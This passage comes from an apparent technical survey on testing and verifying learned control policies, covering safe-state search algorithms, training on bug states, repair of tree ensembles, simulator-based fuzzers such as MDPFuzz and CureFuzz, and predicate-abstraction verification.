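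In a separate experiment, the researchers analysed whole runs. The unrestricted search found at least one fault in 86% of them, and exactly one in nearly all of those. In the control tasks, a run cannot contain more than one fault because each action has only one outcome. The paper does not break down the other 14%. Some of these runs may have started in an unsafe state and so contained no fault, while on others the search may have run out of time or memory.

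The restricted versions were sometimes much slower than the full search and sometimes much faster, so a tester could benefit from running both. The restricted versions also more often reported several faults in a single run, though these are faults only in a weaker sense. For example, a decision may lead from a state where one departure is enough to a state where two are necessary, even though both states are safe.

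### A task that defeats the search

In 2026, Schmalz and Jain proved that TarjanSafe can take exponential time even when the task is small. Their example has a start state, then d layers of two states each, then an end state. Every state has one action, which can lead to either state in the next layer, and the end state leads back to the start. There are no failures, so every state is safe.

The whole task forms a single large cycle. Every provisional verdict depends on the start state, so TarjanSafe can't record any state as safe until it has finished examining the start state. Until then, it has to re-examine a state each time the search reaches that state by another path. The number of paths doubles with each layer, so 30 layers with 62 states in total give more than a billion paths.

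(Schmalz and Jain state the running time as at least proportional to 2^m, where m is the number of actions. Their example has 2d + 2 actions and 2^d paths, so it only shows a growth of about 2^(m/2), which is still exponential.)

A method from the theory of two-player games avoids this by working backwards from the failures. It marks an action as dangerous if any of its outcomes is unsafe, and marks a state as unsafe once all its actions are dangerous. On the ordinary ring, it marks the drop in cell 3 as dangerous and then stops, because the other two moves from cell 3 are still unmarked. The method processes each transition at most once, so its running time is linear in the size of the state space.

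In practice, it didn't work on any of the benchmarks, because it has to begin by listing all failure states and there are far too many. If a truck fails by reaching position 16 while each of ten packages can be in any of 20 places, there are about ten trillion failure states that differ only in where the packages are. The program ran out of memory before it took the first step backwards. Schmalz and Jain also tried binary decision diagrams, which can store large sets of states compactly, but the diagrams grew too large after a few steps.

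### Improving a policy until it is safe

Schmalz and Jain's own algorithm, iPI, is a form of policy iteration that starts with some policy and repairs it in rounds. In each round, it follows the current policy from the starting state, visiting no state more than once. When it reaches a known unsafe state, it returns to the previous state and tries another action there. If all actions in a state lead to unsafe states, it marks that state as unsafe too. The algorithm stops when a round reaches no unsafe state, which proves the starting state safe, or when it marks the starting state as unsafe.

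If TarjanSafe returns to a state before determining whether it is safe, it examines the state again. iPI instead treats the state as possibly safe and continues. In the layered task, iPI visits each of the 62 states once and finishes after one round.

The drawback is that a round can end with a policy that still fails. Suppose the search goes from the start to state x and from there to y, whose only action leads back to x. The search accepts y as possibly safe. It then finds that x can also lead straight to a failure and marks x as unsafe. Back at the start, it tries another action, which leads to y. Because it has already visited y in this round, it accepts y again, even though y leads to x. The next round corrects this mistake.

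Each round either settles the question or marks at least one new state as unsafe, so there can't be more rounds than states. The table compares the running times, where n is the number of states, m is the number of actions over all states, and b is the largest number of outcomes of an action. The size of a policy is the number of states it can reach from the starting state.

| Algorithm | Best case, if a safe policy exists | Worst case |
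|---|---|---|
| TarjanSafe | size of the smallest safe policy | exponential |
| Backward propagation | number of failure states | proportional to bm |
| iPI | size of the smallest safe policy | at most proportional to bmn |

On larger versions of the earlier benchmarks, with up to 80 integer variables, iPI and TarjanSafe performed about equally well. Both settled most states quickly, and iPI needed more than a second for only a few.

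Schmalz and Jain designed a new task, Flappy Bird, to produce a clear difference between TarjanSafe and iPI. A bird flies from left to right past fixed obstacles and starts again on the left when it reaches the right side. It chooses whether to move up or down, and each move may also take it forward. As in the layered task, many paths lead through the same states and back to the start. For safe states, TarjanSafe's running time grew exponentially compared with iPI's. For unsafe states, the two did equally well, because a search can often prove a state unsafe without going through all the paths.

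The theoretical advantage therefore appears in practice, but only in a domain that the researchers built to show it. Since iPI did no worse elsewhere, a tester loses little by using it. The comparison does not include general FOND planners, although Schmalz and Jain show that these could also answer the question if every action outside the failure states is given an artificial goal as a possible outcome. Under fairness, a policy that avoids failure forever must then eventually reach this goal.

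They also varied the order in which iPI tries the actions. Trying the tested policy's own choice first worked no better than using the order in the model, and sorting the actions took extra time.

### Training on the bugs

A tester can improve a policy without locating its faults. Reinforcement learning, which improves a policy through trial and error using rewards, can start some training runs in known bug states. The policy then gets more practice where it does badly, but has to find better decisions itself. *Specifying and Testing $k$-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (2022) describes an early version, which alternates between testing and training and gradually increases the share of training runs that start from bugs. It favours recently found bugs but keeps older ones so that the policy doesn't forget them. The resulting policies consistently had fewer bugs than those trained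 normally, and their rewards were no lower.

Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, developed this further by using π-fuzz's comparison of easier and harder states. Before training, they generate a pool of 500 or 1,000 pairs of states, one easier than the other. At regular intervals during training, they run the current policy several times from both states of each pair. If every run from the easier state receives less reward than its counterpart from the harder one, they add the easier state to a collection of bugs. A state that fails several rounds of tests appears several times in the collection, so training is more likely to start from it.

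Too much practice on bugs could make the policy worse from ordinary initial states. The probability of starting from a bug is therefore

$$p = \alpha (1 - \Delta),$$

where Δ is the average change in reward from one run to the next, as a fraction of the highest reward. If rewards are steady, p is close to α, which was 0.5 in five of the six domains. If they fluctuate by 40% on average, p falls to 0.3.

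The group compared this method with standard training in six simple games and driving simulations, with five training runs each. To separate the effect on bugs from the effect on performance, they compared only policies that earned similar rewards:

| Domain | Effect on the number of bugs |
|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | lower at every reward level |
| Highway | substantially lower across reward levels |
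| Dynamic Obstacle | slightly lower on average at every level |
| Go To Object | mixed at lower rewards, lower at the two highest levels |
| Intersection | lower at some levels, higher at one |
| Bipedal | lower for some policies, otherwise about the same |

The method reduced performance only slightly, with training producing high-reward policies somewhat less often but still producing some at the highest level in every domain. Eniser and colleagues suspect that it does worst where reinforcement learning is already unstable, as in Bipedal, because the policy loses the ability to start normally while it trains on bugs. In domains with few bugs, such as Go To Object, the policy may memorise those particular states, so the team used a lower α there.

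The same pool supplies the states for practice and for counting bugs, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement extends to states outside the pool. The bug count could also fall because the policy gets worse when run from the harder states, and the comparison then no longer reveals its mistakes from the easier ones. Comparing policies with similar rewards makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

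In their 2025 work on policy selection, Eisenhut and colleagues used testing more simply, to help choose between versions of a policy saved during training.

### Forbidding individual decisions

Retraining may not remove a particular bug, but Cascioli and colleagues guarantee that faults in their tree ensembles will be removed. In each tree, a series of tests on the state leads to a leaf, which holds a number for every action. The policy takes the applicable action with the highest total over all trees.

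To repair a fault, the program changes the numbers in the trees' leaves so that the policy no longer chooses the faulty action in that state, while keeping the total change as small as possible. Suppose a policy has two trees. In one state, their leaves give accelerating 0.6 and 0.5, and braking 0.4 and 0.5, so accelerating wins by 1.1 to 0.9. Lowering the first number for accelerating to just under 0.4 makes the policy brake. With thousands of faults, these requirements interact, so the program passes them to an optimisation solver. If two faulty states reach the same leaf in every tree but need conflicting changes, the program adds a tree that separates them.

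The repair forbids the faulty action without checking whether its replacement is safe. If the replacement is also a fault, a later round of fuzzing and fault analysis can find it and forbid it too. The list of forbidden decisions only grows, and every safe state has at least one action that isn't a fault. So if the task is finite and every initial state is safe, the process ends with a safe policy, given unlimited time and memory.

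Trees suit this approach because the decision in each state depends on only one leaf per tree, or 20 leaves in the initial policies, whereas any weight in a neural network may affect any decision. For neural policies, Jain and colleagues suggest using faults for further training or to build a shield guaranteed to avoid known faults, but they did not test either.

Repairing a leaf also affects every other state that reaches it. This can correct similar mistakes that the fuzzer never found, or damage decisions that were fine. To measure the effect, Cascioli and colleagues also tried penalty trees, which forbid the same decisions but only in the faulty states. The table shows results for eight of their tasks. The numbers in brackets are the sizes of the truck tasks, and the two Blocksworld rows are different versions with eight blocks. "Unsafe" is the percentage of initial states from which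 the policy is unsafe, and "goal" is the percentage of runs that reach the goal.

| Task | Unsafe before | Unsafe, leaves changed | Unsafe, penalty trees | Goal before | Goal, leaves changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld CI | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.0 | 77.7 |
| Blocksworld CA | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 91.8 | 37.3 |
| Beluga, 5 jigs | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 69.4 | 100.0 |
| One-way truck (30, 20) | 100.0 | 1.2 | 95.3 | 0.0 | 98.8 |
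| One-way truck (30, 20), icy with parking | 99.9 | 21.1 | 99.7 | 46.2 | 46.2 |
| Two-way truck (15, 10), icy | 100.0 | 0.0 | 99.2 | 17.2 | 13.8 |
| Bouncing Ball | 4.9 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 95.1 | 100.0 |
| Follow Car | 22.4 | 0.0 | 22.4 | 77.6 | 100.0 |

Most of the gain in safety came from the effect on other states. In the Beluga task, penalty trees forbade all 2,574 known faults, but the policy was still unsafe from every initial state, while changing the leaves made it safe. Verification confirmed that result and five others. Repair usually took seconds, but the solver needed 45 hours for this task and ran out of time on a larger Beluga task.

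Cascioli and colleagues conclude that making the policy safer did not make it reach the goal less often, except in Blocksworld. The goal rate also fell in the icy two-way truck task, though by less, from 17.2% to 13.8%. In many tasks it rose, because runs that no longer failed could continue to the goal. In three others, including Transport, the policy never reached the goal before or after the repair, so those tasks are not evidence for or against the conclusion.

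In Blocksworld, the repaired policies got stuck in loops. For the CI version, forbidding a single decision by changing leaves reduced the goal rate from 92.0% to 77.7%. A penalty tree for the same decision made the policy just as safe with a goal rate of 92.8%, so the loss came from changes to decisions in other states. The fault analysis can't detect this loss, because a policy that loops forever without failing has no faults.

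## Simulator-based fuzzing and formal verification as alternatives

Apart from π-fuzz and a few others, the methods so far rely on a planning model. Many learned policies control systems for which nobody has written such a model, like a car in a driving simulator. A tester can still set up a situation in the simulator, run the policy and see whether the car crashes. Formal verification, by contrast, tries to prove that no failure can occur, which requires both a planning model and access to the policy's internals.

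### Fuzzing with only a simulator

*MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) presented a fuzzer of the same name for policies that solve Markov decision processes, tasks in which the environment moves to a new state and gives a numerical reward after each action. The fuzzer observes the states and total reward of a run. It doesn't need the policy's weights or the rules by which the environment changes.

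MDPFuzz changes only the initial state of a run, because changing a later state could produce an impossible sequence, such as a car that jumps sideways between two video frames. It also counts only outright crashes as failures, because one strange decision is weak evidence that a policy is dangerous. When Pang and colleagues forced a driving policy to steer fully left or right at random moments in 1,000 simulated drives, changing 1% of the decisions caused no collisions, and changing half of them caused collisions in only 11.5% of the drives.

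The fuzzer first spends about two hours collecting random initial states. For each one, it measures how strongly the total reward r reacts to a small random change Δ in the state:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{|r - r_\Delta|}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

It then repeats the following steps for 12 hours:

1. Pick a state from the pool, with probability proportional to its sensitivity.
2. Change it slightly, check that the result is a legal initial state, and run the policy from there.
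3. If the policy crashes, record the new state.
4. Otherwise, add the new state to the pool if its run earned less reward than the run from the original state, or if its run is unlike those seen before.

To judge whether a run $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_n$ is unlike earlier ones, MDPFuzz estimates its probability density:

$$p(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{n-1} \frac{p(s_t, s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)}$$

A low value means the run is unfamiliar. Two statistical models estimate the densities, one for single states and one for pairs of consecutive states, and the fuzzer updates both during testing. This takes about a quarter of a second per run in the driving task, regardless of how many runs the fuzzer has already done. Comparing a run with 1,000 stored runs one by one would take 54 seconds.

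Reward guidance has the same weakness as the policy-quality bias, since a low reward may only mean that the situation was hard for any policy. A simulator provides no heuristic estimate to correct for this.

Pang and colleagues tested five policies and found an average of 81 to 162 crashes in each, but the crash rates varied far more than these totals. In CARLA, a detailed driving simulator, one policy crashed from nearly 5% of the mutated states. For ACAS Xu, a system that steers aircraft away from each other, the rate was under 0.1%, but the simulation was fast enough for the fuzzer to try over 160,000 states.

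### Coverage guidance that did not help

In the original experiments, MDPFuzz found more crashes with the density estimate, its measure of coverage, than with reward and sensitivity alone. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) came to the opposite conclusion in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*.

Mazouni and colleagues first examined the published code and found several errors. For example, in a game where three agents must reach landmarks without colliding, the pool held the final states of runs instead of the initial ones. The code also included the version without coverage for only one task, and that version still computed the coverage values before ignoring them. They suspect that the original comparison used such a version, which would have wasted much of its 12 hours.

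After they had repaired the code, the version without coverage found more failures in three of the four tasks, but not in CARLA. They then wrote both versions from scratch, added three tasks, and gave each version 5,000 tests per task. The version without coverage found at least as many failures in all seven tasks, including 33% more in CARLA and 175% more in ACAS Xu. Since both versions ran the same number of tests, the time spent computing coverage can't explain the difference. Computing coverage also more than doubled the total running time in every task except CARLA. They tried 20 combinations of two of the coverage parameters, and none justified using coverage.

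Both versions beat random testing in six of the seven tasks, so the simpler guidance seems useful. In the seventh, Lunar Lander, all three methods found about the same number of failures. The policy failed from only about 0.5% of the initial states in that task. Mazouni and colleagues checked four million evenly spaced initial states and found that the failures were clustered, which should have favoured a fuzzer that searches near promising states. They did not determine why the fuzzers did no better than random testing.

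### Looking for unfamiliar and varied failures

*Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the density estimate with two small neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce its output on every state the fuzzer encounters. The second network's error shrinks on familiar kinds of states and stays large on new ones, so the average error over a run measures how unfamiliar the run is. The fuzzer, CureFuzz, prioritizes initial states whose runs are unfamiliar, earn little reward, or end very differently after a small change to the initial state.

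CureFuzz found more crashes than MDPFuzz in all five policies that Pang and colleagues had tested. On average, CureFuzz found 295 crashes and MDPFuzz 120 for one of the CARLA policies, 268 and 183 for ACAS Xu, and 658 and 126 for BipedalWalker, in which a two-legged robot crosses rough terrain. Without the curiosity measure, CureFuzz's totals on these three fell to 46, 46 and 367, so curiosity clearly helped this fuzzer. The comparison with MDPFuzz is less convincing, because He and colleagues used the published MDPFuzz code, with its slow coverage calculation, and did not test the simpler version that Mazouni and colleagues found to be better.

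Finding many crashes is of limited use if they are all alike. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* addressed this with quality-diversity optimisation, a kind of evolutionary search. The tester chooses a few features that describe how the policy behaves on a run. In one common version, the program divides the possible feature values into a grid and stores, for each cell, the initial state whose run earned the least reward. It mutates the stored states, runs the policy from the new ones, and keeps any that fill an empty cell or lead to less reward than the state already there. The search therefore covers different kinds of behaviour even if one kind produces most of the crashes. In three tasks, this method found more diverse failures than MDPFuzz without needing more tests.

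### Comparing the fuzzers under the same conditions

These studies used different settings and measures, and some left out random testing. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzers with random testing, running each for 12 hours, five times per task. Besides the three fuzzers already described, it included G-Model, which trains a generative model to produce unusual initial states, and SeqDivFuzz, which stops a run early if it resembles previous ones. The paper used an updated version of MDPFuzz because of the replication, but does not specify whether that version still computes coverage.

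The table shows the average number of distinct crashes. The last two columns measure how varied the crashing runs were by the number of groups a clustering program sorted them into. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley.

| Method | MountainCar crashes | BipedalWalker crashes | CARLA crashes | BipedalWalker groups | CARLA groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 | 15.8 | 6.2 |
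| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 | 13.0 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 | 2.0 | 8.4 |
| Quality-diversity search | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 | 16.4 | 4.2 |

Random testing did better than several of the specialised methods, mainly because it has no delay between tests. In MountainCar, random testing's total was within about 2% of MDPFuzz's. MDPFuzz had a clear lead in BipedalWalker. MDPFuzz also had the highest average in CARLA, but the standard deviation over the five runs was more than half that average, so the size of its lead there is uncertain.

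In the 2024 study, CureFuzz found five times as many BipedalWalker crashes as MDPFuzz, but this time it found only a twelfth as many. Its total was exactly 1,000 in every run, the same as the number of states in its starting pool. Kang and colleagues explain that CureFuzz discards states from its pool so quickly that it ran out of them within eight hours. The total may therefore reflect this discarding rule more than the value of curiosity.

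The quality-diversity search found slightly more varied crashes than random testing in BipedalWalker, but less varied ones in CARLA. MDPFuzz's 291 CARLA crashes fell into two groups. Two crashes count as distinct if they differ in the initial state or in the run, so a large total can consist of many small variations on one mistake.

The evaluation also casts doubt on the common practice of measuring a repair with the fuzzer that supplied the crashes, since a policy can evidently improve against one fuzzer while getting worse elsewhere. Pang and colleagues retrained the ACAS Xu policy on its crashes, after which MDPFuzz found 29 crashes instead of 139. He and colleagues reported a 73% drop, measured the same way. When Kang and colleagues retrained a BipedalWalker policy on crashes from the quality-diversity search, that search found 41.5% fewer crashes, but random testing found 15.1% more.

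### Whether the crash was avoidable and the state possible

Pang and colleagues define a bug much as Steinmetz and colleagues do, as a crash from an initial state that an optimal policy could have handled. They argue separately for each environment that this condition holds, and don't describe searching for a better run from the individual state. In CARLA, the tested car starts at rest and the other cars are set up not to cause crashes, so it could always avoid a collision by staying put. This argument works if safety is the only objective, but it ignores the car's need to travel.

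The argument for BipedalWalker is weaker. Pang and colleagues put flat ground between obstacles so that a good walker could get past them, and He and colleagues adopted the same rule. Enişer searched for alternative runs in the same game and found evidence that at least half of the policy's failures were unavoidable. Enişer generated the terrains differently, so the figure may not carry over, but it shows why checking each state is worthwhile. The quality-diversity study records only whether the policy fails.

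Of these fuzzing studies, only Kang and colleagues' checks each crash individually. They run a second, independently trained policy from the same initial state and count the crash only if the second policy succeeds. Like the policy comparison oracles of Sievers and colleagues, this check misses avoidable crashes when both policies fail. In CARLA, it can also count crashes that were unavoidable. Mazouni and colleagues point out that testers can't fully control the simulator's randomness, such as which way other cars turn at a junction. The second policy may therefore succeed because it met easier traffic.

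The fuzzers use limits and the simulator's own checks to keep mutated states possible. CARLA rejects illegal vehicle positions, and the ACAS Xu tests cap the speed of every aircraft at 1,100 feet per second. Such checks ensure that a state is legal but not that it is reachable, whereas random walks in a planning task collect only reachable states. Reachability matters less for a driving test, where almost any legal arrangement of traffic could start a journey, than for a puzzle in which many arrangements can never arise.

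### Proving that a policy is safe

Even if a fuzzer finds no failures, some may still exist. Formal verification can determine whether any do for a whole set of start states at once. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann did this for neural policies in 2022, using predicate abstraction.

A predicate is a yes-or-no statement about a state, such as "the robot is in cell 3, 4 or 5". The verifier groups all states that give the same answers to a chosen list of predicates, and treats each group as one abstract state. It draws a link from group G to group H if

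$$\exists\, s \in G,\ s' \in H: \quad s' \in T(s, \pi(s)),$$

that is, if the policy's action in at least one state of G can lead to a state of H. Starting from the groups that contain start states, it follows the links. Every real step of the policy has a matching link, so if the links never lead to a group containing a failure, no real run can fail.

Policy A always moves +1 on the ring with the pit. The predicates "in the pit" and "in cell 3, 4 or 5" produce three groups: cells 0 to 2, cells 3 to 5, and the pit. An abstraction that ignored the policy would link the second group to the pit, because a drop is possible in cell 3. Policy A never chooses the drop, so the link disappears and the policy is safe from all six cells.

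The grouping can also cause false alarms. Policy B drops into the pit from cell 3 but goes straight to the goal from cells 4 and 5, so it is safe if those two cells are the only start states. The three groups don't show this, because cell 3 shares a group with cells 4 and 5 and links that group to the pit. Adding the predicates "in cell 4 or 5" and "in cell 0" separates the safe part of the run from cell 3, and the proof succeeds. More predicates make the abstraction more accurate but also larger, since n predicates can create up to 2ⁿ groups.

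For a neural policy, the hard part is deciding whether the network chooses a given action for at least one state in a group, without checking each state. In the most common type of network, each hidden neuron outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise. Twenty such neurons can have about a million combinations of "on" and "off", and a solver may have to rule out many of them to check a single link.

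*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* reports that the 2022 method outperformed predicate abstraction that ignores the policy, and worked on more tasks than listing all states or searching for failures up to a fixed run length. The test problems came from planning research, with added failure conditions and uncertain action outcomes. The method needed the network's weights, a formal model of the task and a list of predicates supplied by the user. Most of its speed-ups applied only to networks with the on-off neurons just described.

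In 2024, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues extended the approach to tree ensembles, where the solver has to consider combinations of leaves instead of neurons. Cascioli and colleagues later repaired policies that started with 20 trees. The verifier certified the repaired policy in six tasks and ran out of time or memory in 12. CARLA policies are far beyond what this verifier can handle. The one that Kang and colleagues tested has 1.5 million weights, and nobody has a complete formal model of its environment.

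A proof covers only the model, the start states and the failure condition that the tester specified. It doesn't show that the policy ever reaches the goal. If the verifier finds an unsafe run, a developer would still need a search such as TarjanSafe or iPI to check whether another policy could have avoided the failure.

Some methods require less but give a weaker guarantee. Gros and colleagues (2022) sample runs of a formal model under the policy and estimate how likely the policy is to violate a condition. They don't need the network's weights. If 3,000 independent runs contain no failure, for example, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the probability of failure is below about 0.1%. Corsi and colleagues (2021) need the weights but no model of how the environment changes. They divide the possible inputs into small regions and calculate the share in which the policy violates a rule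 about a single decision. This can show that a car never steers towards a nearby obstacle, but not that a series of individually acceptable decisions never ends in a crash.

### The three approaches side by side

| | Planning-based testing | Simulator-based fuzzing | Predicate abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model required | formal model of the task; the policy can be a black box | simulator with adjustable initial states, usually with rewards | formal model of the task and the inside of the policy |
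| What it finds or proves | individual bugs, often with a better plan | individual crashes | absence of failures from a set of start states |
| Is avoidability checked? | yes, for each confirmed bug | usually argued per environment; Kang and colleagues use a second policy | no; a proof of safety makes the question unnecessary |
| Scale reached | ASNets and graph networks on planning benchmarks, typically up to 100 or 200 candidates per instance | driving policies with 1.5 million weights | six repaired tree ensembles certified, 12 attempts unfinished |

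The last row can't be used to rank the approaches, because the experiments used different tasks and policies. Cascioli and colleagues ran a planning-based fuzzer and a verifier on the same tree ensembles, but none of the studies discussed here compares planning-based testing with MDPFuzz or its successors on the same policy. Cart Pole would be a natural first task for such a comparison, since Jain and colleagues have a formal model of it and Mazouni and colleagues have already tested a policy for it with MDPFuzz.
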